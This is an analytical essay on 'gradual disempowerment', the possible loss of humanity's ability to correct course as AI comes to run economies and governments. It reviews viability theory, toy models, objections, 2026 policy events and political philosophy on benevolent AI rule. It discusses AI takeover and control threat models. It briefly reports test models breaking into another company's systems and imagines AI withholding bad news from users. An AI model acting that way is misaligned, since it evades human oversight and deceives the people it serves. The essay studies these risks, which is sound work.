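*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) notes that outside the viability kernel, even the most severe control may fail to keep a system within its limits. The remaining options it lists are to relax the limits, find more effective controls or change how the system itself behaves. A claim that a society has passed the point of no return therefore always depends on which policies are assumed to be available, and someone can challenge it by proposing another.

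Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, explain the possible situations with a boat on a river. The river has sunny parts, where life is good, and dark parts, where it is not. People can row against a gentle current but not against rapids. In a "shelter" they can stop rowing and stay in the sun forever. In a "backwater" they can no longer reach a shelter, but they can stay in the sun if they never stop rowing. In an "abyss" they cannot avoid ending up in the dark for good. Kittel and colleagues distinguish sunny abysses from dark ones, so a boat can still be in the sun when it is already certain to end up in the dark for good.

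Heitzig and colleagues' example of a backwater is a "machine world", in which people control nature in minute detail and can never stop, because they have changed the ecosystem irreversibly. They could still live well there indefinitely. In gradual disempowerment, however, it would also matter who was in control. If AI systems managed the world and people had no part in it, people might stay prosperous for ever, and a modeller who had defined "acceptable" as "prosperous" would find nothing wrong.

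To describe the loss of the ability to correct course, a model has to include that ability in what counts as acceptable and limit the available policies to those people are able to choose. The mathematics works equally well with or without these requirements. It can make each side's definition precise, but it can't show which is right.

### A toy model

A small model can show how a society might be past the threshold while its conditions are improving. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers come from no data. Let *H* be the amount of harm that some problem is doing, and let *c* be people's capacity to reduce it. They change at these rates per year:

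d*H*/d*t* = *g* − *c*

d*c*/d*t* = *r* − *kH*

Harm would grow by *g* a year if nobody did anything, and people's efforts reduce that growth by *c*. Capacity would rebuild by *r* a year if there were no harm, but each unit of harm reduces capacity by *k*. In the model, people always use all their capacity, which is also the best they can do, since less harm now means more capacity later.

Let *g* = 2, *r* = 1 and *k* = 0.25. To find the threshold, define a society's margin as *m* = *c* − *H*/2. Its rate of change is

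d*m*/d*t* = (1 − *H*/4) − (2 − *c*)/2 = *m*/2

A positive margin therefore keeps growing and people eventually end the harm, while a negative margin keeps falling and they eventually lose all their capacity. The threshold between these outcomes is the line *c* = *H*/2, where the margin is zero.

Suppose two societies both start with a harm of 6, so each needs a capacity of more than 3. The stronger has a capacity of 3.2 and the weaker has 2.8.

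| Year | Harm, stronger society | Capacity, stronger society | Harm, weaker society | Capacity, weaker society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |

After six years, the stronger society has almost eliminated the harm, while the weaker one has almost no capacity left. Yet they look similar for the first two years, when both harm and capacity fall in each society. In the weaker society, harm falls to 5.2 over about 2.2 years before it starts to rise. An official who followed only the harm statistics would report more than two years of improvement, although no policy in the model could have saved that society even at the start.

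During those 2.2 years, the weaker society's shortfall triples from 0.2 to 0.6. An outside rescuer would have to supply a little over 0.2 units of capacity on the first day, but three times as much if they waited until harm was visibly rising. If people regarded any harm below 5.5 as acceptable, the weaker society would spend nearly three years in acceptable conditions even though its eventual loss was already certain. Kittel and colleagues call such a state a sunny abyss.

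The stronger society is not very safe either. If its people had the same capacity but did not use it, harm would grow by 2 a year and wear that capacity down. They would cross the threshold after about seven weeks. People can therefore permanently lose their capacity by leaving it unused.

But suppose the weaker society could reform its institutions so that capacity rebuilt by 1.2 a year instead of 1. The threshold would move to *c* = *H*/2 − 0.4. With a harm of 6, people would need a capacity of only 2.6, and their 2.8 would be enough. So whether they were already past the threshold depends on whether they could have made such a reform, which we can't determine from the equations. Much of the disagreement about permanence in real societies is probably about whether such reforms are possible.

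The model leaves out chance, outside help and any limit on how much capacity people can build. With random shocks, the sharp line would become a zone in which recovery grew less and less likely. The early improvement does not depend on the exact numbers. It can happen whenever people can still reduce the harm but the harm erodes their capacity faster than they rebuild it. Whether AI would put any real society in that position is an empirical question.

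### Four test cases

The definitions agree about a society that has lost everything and one that has lost nothing, but they differ on some less obvious cases.

Suppose that AI runs the economy and most of the government, and that people are rich and content. They can veto any decision, and although they have never done so, a veto would work. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, this society has not reached the endpoint, because its people still have a practical way to change the arrangements. Viability theory leads to the same conclusion, because a policy that leads back is available. Chin and colleagues count only what a system will do in operation, so their answer would depend on whether people would use the veto if they had reason to. The model in Sahoo gives a more pessimistic result, because unused capacity in it decays by 9% a year. The paper also lists a falling rate of challenges to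 AI decisions among its warning signs.

These answers depend partly on whether a veto keeps working when nobody uses it. A fire extinguisher can hang on a wall for years and still work, but using a veto well may require judgement that people acquire only through practice. If so, an unused veto will not stay effective for long. People could prevent this by holding drills in which they occasionally overrule the AI on something minor and check what happens.

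Now suppose everything is the same except that the veto has no effect and nobody can repair it. People are just as rich, just as content and just as unlikely to try the veto. For Sienicki and Sienicki, this is permanent disempowerment. It also fails Chin and colleagues' test, because people could not reset their goals if they wanted to, and whatever the AI provides would arrive whether or not they had chosen it. But a modeller who counted every prosperous state as acceptable would say nothing had gone wrong, as long as the prosperity lasted. *Disempowerment spirals* is hard to apply here because there is no obvious threat, unless the delegation itself counts as one.

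Comparing the two veto societies gives the best argument for defining the endpoint by the ability to recover. Under any definition based on wealth, satisfaction or people's record of decisions, the two societies count as identical, even though only one of them could change course. Someone who cares only about how people's lives actually go may accept this consequence, because the difference will never affect anyone if nobody ever has a reason to use the veto.

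The definitions also differ on whether a dictatorship counts as the endpoint. Suppose one man commands all the AI systems and they reliably obey him. He can notice problems, change his mind and have his new orders carried out, while everybody else has permanently lost any say. If "humanity" keeps control as long as at least one human has it, the endpoint has not arrived. Sienicki and Sienicki leave the question open because they don't specify how influence has to be distributed among people. Chin and colleagues always ask who is in control, and they would say the dictator is and his subjects are not. But they also describe humanity's control as a collective capacity, which one man cannot have on his own. In viability theory, the answer depends on whether the available policies include those that only the dictator could choose.

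A society under such a dictator has lost its ability to correct course, since his subjects cannot agree on a change and carry it out, but AI has not escaped human direction altogether. The dictator may also be worse at correcting course than he appears, because people who fear him have reason to hide bad news. His society probably lost this ability through a takeover, which calls for different precautions from a gradual loss.

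Finally, suppose that people have everything they need to change course except the knowledge that they should. They have working vetoes, competent officials and enough trust to act together, but they will only ever receive reports that all is well. Chin and colleagues would say that they are not in control, because a control loop that cannot sense its surroundings is broken. *Disempowerment spirals* would count this as a loss of reasoning capacity. Viability theory in its basic form gives the opposite answer, because a policy exists that would lead back to an acceptable state. The definition does not require that anybody could ever have a reason to adopt that policy.

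A modeller can fix this by counting only policies that depend on what people are able to observe. The result then depends on whether people could discover the truth. If they could do so by sending someone to look, but never do, they have a capacity they are not using. If nothing they could do would reveal it, they are like people locked out of a safe whose combination nobody knows. Some sequence of turns would open it, and they are free to try any sequence, but it would be strange to say they are able to open the safe.

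## The argument that resistance or well-aligned AI would prevent it

In the scenarios described so far, people lose their influence without much resistance. Some critics find that implausible, since people have often fought over new technology and might do so again while they could still win. Others think people would have little need to fight if everyone had an AI that served them faithfully, because it would warn them that they were going to lose influence and help them prevent it.

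### Feedback that works against the drift

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In both, he says, each failure leads to the next, and nothing counteracts them as a thermostat does when a room gets too hot. He blames technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. He prefers an image from a history of military technology by Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

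The charge is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolts at length, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. They say much less about what would happen if people used these means early, while they still worked. Jedlička's mechanisms are relevant to that case.

He starts with interpretation, arguing that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for them.

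People can then organise around such beliefs. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in recent hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and American screenwriters' 2023 campaign for rules on AI. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

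Resistance could also grow because, according to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value become motivated to win it back. For example, a teenager brought up partly by an AI tutor that monitors and corrects her might come to resent AI in general.

Countries also differ in how they might respond to AI. Jedlička thinks the European Union's traditions of regulation and social security may help it absorb job losses, while China's Communist Party can control deployment directly, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. A "global and permanent" loss of influence would have to happen under all these systems. This is a good objection to the word "global", but the Chinese case supports it less than it seems to, because a party that restrains AI to keep its own power does not give its citizens any say by doing so.

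Several of the mechanisms could just as well speed up disempowerment. Jedlička expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with money and political influence. He also expects some people to grow fond of AI systems, citing an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not talk, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Early choices can also be hard to undo, as with the railway gauge that British law settled in 1846. His mechanisms are therefore better evidence that the future is hard to predict than that it is safe. He largely accepts this, since he wants forecasters to consider more possible futures and does not claim to have a predictive model.

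### A social rupture before the technology arrives

Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity", a rupture in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, so protest alone would not qualify. Such a reaction could make a well-founded prediction fail, much as a bank run can make a false prediction come true.

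The obvious reply to the resistance argument is that resistance depends on the leverage that AI would erode. People can be angry without being needed, but they usually have to be needed for their anger to get results. Even the Luddites, as Jedlička concedes, often had only a short-lived direct effect, and they lived in an economy that could not run without workers. A revolt by people whom neither employers nor the army needed would have much worse prospects. The best answer is that people who act on a forecast can do so while they still have their jobs, their votes and sympathetic soldiers. The reply is therefore much stronger against late resistance than against early resistance.

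It is harder to say whether people would act early enough. Judging by the wage model of Kulveit and colleagues, workers might have the most leverage when they feel the least need for it. The ozone case is only partly encouraging, because governments agreed on a treaty only after scientists had measured the damage. Jedlička himself thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning. By then it might be too late, and he warns that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order or fix a society's path permanently. He also points out that societies that escaped earlier technological traps are a biased sample, because those that didn't are no longer around to study.

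### Slow diffusion and time to adapt

People would have more time to react if AI changed society slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products that use them and adopting those products each have their own speed limits. A new model may be ready in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to buy software, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. They therefore expect transformative effects to take decades. Meanwhile, they expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of many jobs. They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

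Some of what has happened since fits their view. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column from November 2026, describes AI adoption by mainstream businesses as slow overall. It contrasts the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI had released with the columnist's bank, which still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

Gradual disempowerment could take decades, so slow change is not in itself an objection to it. The important disagreement is whether institutions will keep needing people. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over any work that can be specified as a task, leaving people with the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He is commenting on a chart of how much of Anthropic's own AI research was being carried out by its AI model, Claude. He points to programmers as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all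 the code in many teams, but those teams still need people, and software has come out only moderately faster.

If Narayanan is right, the argument of Kulveit and colleagues fails because its first assumption, that AI would replace people at nearly everything, is false. But the number of people needed for the remaining work also matters. If a few thousand specialists did it, they might have enormous leverage while everyone else had very little. And a worker whose job is to control AI could still be the official who signs several hundred benefit decisions a day and has no time to find the bad ones.

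Narayanan has also become more explicit about where his view might stop applying. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves in a continuing cycle. In the September note, he calls the human bottleneck essential for staying in control and says that a fully closed cycle of self-improvement could break the balance. He would rather regulate that cycle than limit computing power. This brings him closer to Kulveit and colleagues than the word "normal" suggests, since both think human control depends on the work still needing people. They disagree mainly about how likely that need is to disappear.

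That disagreement may not take decades to settle. In the weekly newsletter *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continue, but also that they might not. Narayanan answers that even self-improving AI would run into bottlenecks outside the laboratory. If he is right, people would still have time, though less than in 2025, when the original essay could treat such a sudden jump as too unlikely to plan for.

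### A faithful AI for everyone

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in an online exchange with Kulveit and his co-authors. He assumed that developers had solved what he calls single-single alignment, in which one AI faithfully serves one person, and that a faithful AI cost hardly more than any other. People could then have AI representatives that managed their property, followed politics for them and warned them of threats to their influence. Anyone who didn't want a representative could still ask an honest AI what was likely to happen.

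Greenblatt thinks ordinary self-interest would be the main thing preventing disempowerment. A company director might learn from her AI that a proposed reorganisation would let the company run itself and leave the board with no real power. She would vote against it to keep her own power, even if she didn't care about humanity and had no agreement with anyone else. Shareholders and ministers would have similar reasons to seek and follow such advice. Everybody would be disempowered only if a great many powerful people made the same mistake about their own interests while good advice was freely available.

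People in this world would not need to do useful work as long as they owned something. Someone with a thousandth of the world's wealth and an AI as capable as anyone else's could copy whatever strategies were working for others, and so keep roughly that share. Staying alive would also be cheap. Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of the world's present output, a share that would shrink as the economy grew. Another participant replied that living as comfortably as people do now would cost closer to all of present output, and Greenblatt answered that he meant only survival.

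He denies that humans as a whole would lose control to something that is not human, but he does not claim that most people would do well. He takes seriously the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power, and thinks wealth and power could become extremely unequal. A representative can only defend what its owner has, and most people have little apart from their ability to work.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as the endpoint. Greenblatt's claim could hold in a world where a few people direct obedient AI systems and everyone else lives on what those few choose to provide. But society as a whole would have lost its ability to correct course.

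### When faithful representatives fail together

Kulveit and colleagues reply that even representatives who each serve their own client perfectly may fail to solve collective action problems, where everyone would benefit from an agreement but nobody benefits from holding back alone. One co-author gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with brilliant AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, but they might also race to make threats they could not take back, or the weaker side might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing out later. The co-author is unsure, but thinks the outcome depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

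The same person offers an analogy with monkeys whose forest borders a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue for them sincerely. But other people in the city care only about growth, and they outbid the monkeys for land year after year. The representatives can see this happening but cannot stop it. Even monkeys with shares in the city's companies eventually have to sell them to pay the rent. Greenblatt would presumably ask why shares that grow with the city's economy could not cover the rent.

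Much of this depends on whether keeping people in charge reduces a group's resources once or every year. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources, and one of them insists on human control. If it loses a tenth of its resources at the start as a result, and both groups then grow at the same rate, it will keep about 47% of the total indefinitely. But if human control instead slows its growth to 20% a year while the other group grows by 25%, its share will fall to 31% after twenty years and to less than 12% after fifty. These numbers are invented, but Greenblatt says he and his opponents differ on this point. He expects a one-time loss and takes them to be assuming one that continues indefinitely.

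Even in the second case, the slower group keeps getting richer. It loses influence relative to the other group, but it would lose its means of living only if the other group took them or priced it out of what it needed. One of Greenblatt's opponents assumed that whichever group was stronger at the end of each week would survive, and Greenblatt asked why both could not. One group might not survive a war, but less profitable firms often stay in a market for years with a smaller share.

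The other side also questions whom AI would serve. Companies and governments develop and deploy most AI, and a system loyal to a company may not be loyal to its staff, its customers or even its chief executive. One reply to Greenblatt imagines a citizen who asks a helpful, law-abiding AI about the country's direction. The AI agrees that the government needs massive reform, but says it cannot advise on anything destabilising and offers some help with mental health instead. Greenblatt's assumption rules this out, since that AI is not fully on the citizen's side. But meeting his assumption takes more than a technical solution, because somebody has to sell people AI systems that are loyal to their users before the seller and the state, and governments have to allow it.

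An AI that is faithful to a person can also be faithful to her wish not to think about something. If she would rather not hear bad news about her company or her country, an AI that withholds it is doing as she asked, and she may still be ruined. Developers could build AI that gives more weight to what people would want after reflection, but they would then be deciding which of people's wishes counted, which is a different kind of influence over them.

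Experiments give each side some support. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews research on a game in which a group must reach a shared goal or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when players delegated their decisions to an artificial agent, whether they chose a ready-made one or programmed their own. This is direct evidence that delegation can make collective action easier, at least when everyone shares the goal and knows the rules. The review also warns that high inequality may discourage people from using such agents even where they would help most.

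In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grid worlds in which an AI assistant helped one user, and measured the effect on a bystander's ability to act. The bystander lost some of that ability in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending largely on the assistant's objective and capability, even though the assistant was not told to harm anyone. Greenblatt could answer that the bystander needed an assistant too, and the experiments covered only one assistant with one user. But they show that a person without a representative may be worse off when others have one, which matters if representatives are expensive or work better for those who pay more.

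### The pushback of 2026

Both sceptical positions predict that people who see a loss of control coming will try to prevent it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies did so by asking the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Both companies welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

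The letter resembles the start of a social singularity, because the signatories want to prepare for automated AI research before it arrives. They were also reacting to OpenAI's disclosure days earlier that two of its test models had broken into another company's systems. They ask only for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. The Decoder reports that a signatory at Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic.

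According to the letter, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* quotes a signatory from OpenAI who says that it is by default in each company's interest to push the accelerator all the way down, even if it is not in humanity's. The hammer-factory owner faces the same problem. The signatories, who help build AI, have more leverage than most because AI companies compete to employ them. But the letter is about automating the research that gives them this leverage, so a similar letter in a few years might have much less influence.

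Anthropic had already given way to the same pressure. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. In September Amodei argued for coordination in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. By November, OpenAI had what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Both companies had paused some work after the summer's security incidents, but Mowshowitz's newsletter of 19 November also lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public that day, which would give it more investors to satisfy.

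The White House has responded with a voluntary accord on controls and audits for the most advanced models, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that such commitments can still shape what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the auditors publish their findings, outsiders will have better information, but the accord does not give anyone the power to make a company stop.

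American states can pass binding AI laws, but this resistance has met counter-resistance, much as Jedlička expects. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although an industry group had asked him to veto it. But Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

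In Utah, a Republican legislator named Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it failed in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in his party's primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back. This is a small example of the last step in correcting course, in which people who failed can still try again. Fiefia also opposes a proposal in Congress to block some state laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". That delay could matter a great deal if people's leverage is shrinking.

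The November midterm elections may strengthen the states' position. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A sponsor of the leading House bill on AI had sought to limit what states could require of developers, but in November she proposed letting them keep any laws more protective than the federal one. The poll doesn't show what voters want done, though, and people worried about their electricity bills may not care who controls AI in thirty years. The election's winners also haven't agreed how to respond. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

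## The argument that humanity never steered itself, or could safely stop

Some writers doubt that anyone has ever steered a new technology. Committee chairs who protect their own workload while a technology spreads, for example, do little to steer it. These writers accept that AI may take over much of what people do, but argue that people would not lose control of their future because they never had it. Others think people could give up control and be no worse off, as long as whatever replaced them governed well.

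### Whether there was any control to lose

Lee (2021) argues in *Are We Losing Control?* that people cannot lose control because they never had it. He finds it absurd to imagine 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything. Lee has been an engineer for 40 years and doesn't think engineers are in control either. He came to see that his programming tools and existing software shaped his work more than his own decisions did, and that users determined whether it survived. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copy only the boats that come back from sea, so in a sense the sea determines the design.

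On this view, bad outcomes can happen without bad people. In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) adds that even if every deliberate design decision were ethical, there would be little assurance of a good result. In his earlier essay, he cites privacy laws, which bind companies but have done little to protect privacy, partly because users accept terms that tell them how companies will use their data.

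Chin and colleagues cite Lee and concede much of his point, accepting that humanity has no seat of authority and no agreed goals. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history. Their examples of humanity setting goals include the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that the United States never ratified and Canada later left. The ozone treaty, which they also mention, is a much better example.

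Lee does not recommend giving up, however. He thinks people can influence technology through incentives, penalties and public education, much as gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. This ability to correct errors is weak and scattered, but people could still lose it, and the loss could matter a great deal.

A society can depend heavily on corrections too small for anyone to see in a given year. Suppose that random events move a society about one unit each year, either toward or away from where its people want it to be, and that people undo only 5% of the accumulated error each year. Their efforts would typically remove about 0.16 units a year, which few would notice beside the new shocks, but they would keep the typical error at about 3.2 units. Without any correction, it would reach 10 units after a century and 32 after a thousand years. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that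 people keep wanting the same thing, which Lee would probably dispute.

Lee could answer that evolution corrects errors by itself, since bad boats sink. But this protects the fishermen only because they are in the boats, and a boat without a crew could also stay afloat. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions may stop relying on people, this process could still weed out institutions that fail but no longer weed out what harms people. Lee's account makes gradual disempowerment easier to believe, because it explains how a society could end up in a state that nobody chose.

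In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl regards corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as already superintelligent, because they can do things that no individual can. He still warns that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they then lack the feedback that would keep them stable. He gives the example of Japanese factories after the Second World War, where managers told line workers about the wider production process and the workers used this to improve their own steps, so the factory relied on its workers to learn even though its combined knowledge exceeded any one worker's. The long history of such collective systems therefore doesn't show, on Weyl's account, that people have nothing new to fear.

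Anyone who claims that people would lose the ability to correct course has to say what baseline they are using. The present is a more useful baseline than full collective control, which never existed, or the past, where the answer depends on the year and on whose influence counts. In 1800, most of the world's people had no vote and many were slaves or serfs. The comparison should cover what people can correct now and what they could correct later, separately for towns, countries and the world. A town can sometimes close a polluting factory, and a country can reform its pensions. The world as a whole corrects much less, and greenhouse gases have continued to build up more than thirty years after the first climate treaty.

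If people lost only the global ability to correct course, they would therefore lose something real but modest. Kulveit and colleagues need the larger claim that people everywhere would also lose their local and national abilities. People might also keep everything they have now but miss a chance to become much better at governing themselves. That would be a great pity, but a missed gain should not be counted as lost control.

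### A well-run world without people in charge

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, wants more people to study gradual disempowerment, but it also gives the case for worrying less about it. It says some versions could look like a utopia, in which people flourish while benevolent AI systems expertly manage society and fundamentally control it. Or humanity might one day be happy to leave the future to AI systems that it considers worthy descendants. The organisation worries about a handover that people did not intend and few would endorse, such as one in which people are replaced by systems that have no conscious experiences.

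The utopia offers more than relative disempowerment, because its managers would care how people's lives went. Someone who judges a society by how well its members live may find nothing to regret in it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, thinks much of the AI industry already takes the end of human primacy for granted. He called this the "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. A silent consensus is hard to verify, so his account is best treated as one insider's impression. Ball himself rejects the consensus. He grants that no "we" controls the world, but thinks people are still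 collectively its main actors because no other species seriously competes with them for its resources.

Ball also thinks believers in the consensus have misjudged the pace. He said that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But he admitted that he could be wrong, especially if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete companies run by people.

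He has more trouble explaining why people should stay in charge. He appeals to history, arguing that people built civilisation and it belongs to them. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critique in the student publication The Harvard Salient, objects that he values human activity merely because it is human. The objection is fair, since inheriting a hospital from the grandparents who built it does not make someone the right person to run it.

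A month after the lecture, AI companies quarrelled publicly over whether people should willingly give up control to AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises her sources as describing a consensus among some Anthropic employees that people will and should safely hand over authority. The sources were unnamed and Anthropic disputed the portrayal, so this is weak evidence of what its staff believe. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang all publicly oppose a handover.

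In his reply, quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei gives a better reason than Ball does. Defenders of autocracy have claimed since antiquity that it makes better decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He says the same argument applies to government by AI.

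He distinguishes AI that governs from AI that does particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate. In the gradual disempowerment argument, this is the main difficulty, because a government that automated its budget forecasts, its benefit decisions and then its legal drafting might never explicitly decide to hand over control. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic say over how to use machines that replace people comes too late, because nobody voted on whether companies should build them.

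### Why it might matter that people can remove their rulers

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined the old case for rule by the wise, which he called guardianship. Guardians would have to know what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and reliably want to. Dahl doubted that any group could show it met this standard. Technical knowledge does not settle political choices, because most of them involve weighing one good against another. An engineer can estimate how many lives a lower speed limit would save, but engineering cannot determine how much extra travel time saving a life is worth.

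Dahl did not object to relying on experts. A patient who takes a doctor's advice can still refuse the operation or find another doctor, whereas people ruled by guardians have given up the final decision. He also thought that people develop morally by taking responsibility for shared decisions, and that even excellent guardians would prevent this.

A very capable AI could answer part of this by asking every citizen about trade-offs like the speed limit, which might reveal far more about what they want than an election does. Somebody would still have to decide how to combine conflicting answers and check that the AI had done it properly. The point about moral development applies however good the guardian is, but it will persuade only those who think taking part in politics is good for people.

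The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with her as they please, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind, so he has good reason to keep the master happy. By this standard, people under a benevolent AI manager would be unfree from the first day.

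The critics Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that people's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use takes away very little freedom. Much of the dispute about benevolent management is over whether this is right. Defenders of such management ask people to accept an enormous power because its holder will probably treat them well. Carter and Kramer could consider that a good reason, but Pettit considers it irrelevant.

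Pettit's argument also works better against a ruler than against a gradual loss of control with no one in charge. He thinks only agents can dominate people, meaning individuals or groups able to interfere on purpose. If people lost control to an automated economy that no human or AI directed as a whole, they would have no master. Pettit says impersonal obstacles of that kind "condition" freedom without compromising it. An AI that managed society as a single agent would clearly be a ruler in his sense, but the production web in Critch and Russell's story might not be.

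In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper made an argument that does not depend on any theory of freedom. He proposed that people ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule. He valued democracy most for letting people get rid of a government without bloodshed. Voters can do this without being wise, as long as they notice that things have gone badly and vote for somebody else.

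Suppose an elected government rules well for ten years on average before it makes a serious mistake, and voters then take four years to replace it. The country will have bad government for 4 years in every 14, or about 29% of the time. Now suppose an AI manager has only a one in a thousand chance each year of making a serious mistake that it cannot recognise, but nobody can remove it. For about the first 336 years, the AI would be less likely than the elected government to be ruling badly. After that it would be more likely, and the probability would keep rising.

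These numbers are also invented, but they show that Popper's argument requires a long horizon and mistakes that the ruler cannot find for itself. A person who cares mainly about the next hundred years might therefore reasonably choose the AI. A defender of AI management could also say that a sufficiently intelligent system would find all its mistakes. It might well find its errors of reasoning. But if its goals differed slightly from people's, it would see some of what they consider mistakes as successes, and more intelligence would not give it a reason to stop.

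If people could replace the same AI within four years of a mistake, the country would be badly governed only about 0.4% of the time. Most of the benefit in this example comes from having both a competent ruler and the power to remove it.

### Handing over for a time, or for good

A revocable handover would give people much of what they want from benevolent management. Chin and colleagues suggest how an organisation might carry one out by adapting the Peter Principle, the joke that organisations promote people until they reach a job they do badly. An employer could promote an AI system in small, reversible steps until it did worse than whatever it had replaced, then demote it by one step. The employer would also need a plan for recovering lost abilities if it stopped using the AI altogether.

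This suits customer service, where complaints arrive within days. It is harder to apply to governing a country, because a bad education policy may take twenty years to show its effects, and by then the officials who could have taken back control may have retired. As with the unused veto, people might keep the right to end the arrangement but lose the ability to use it, so a handover is revocable in practice only if people could still run things afterwards.

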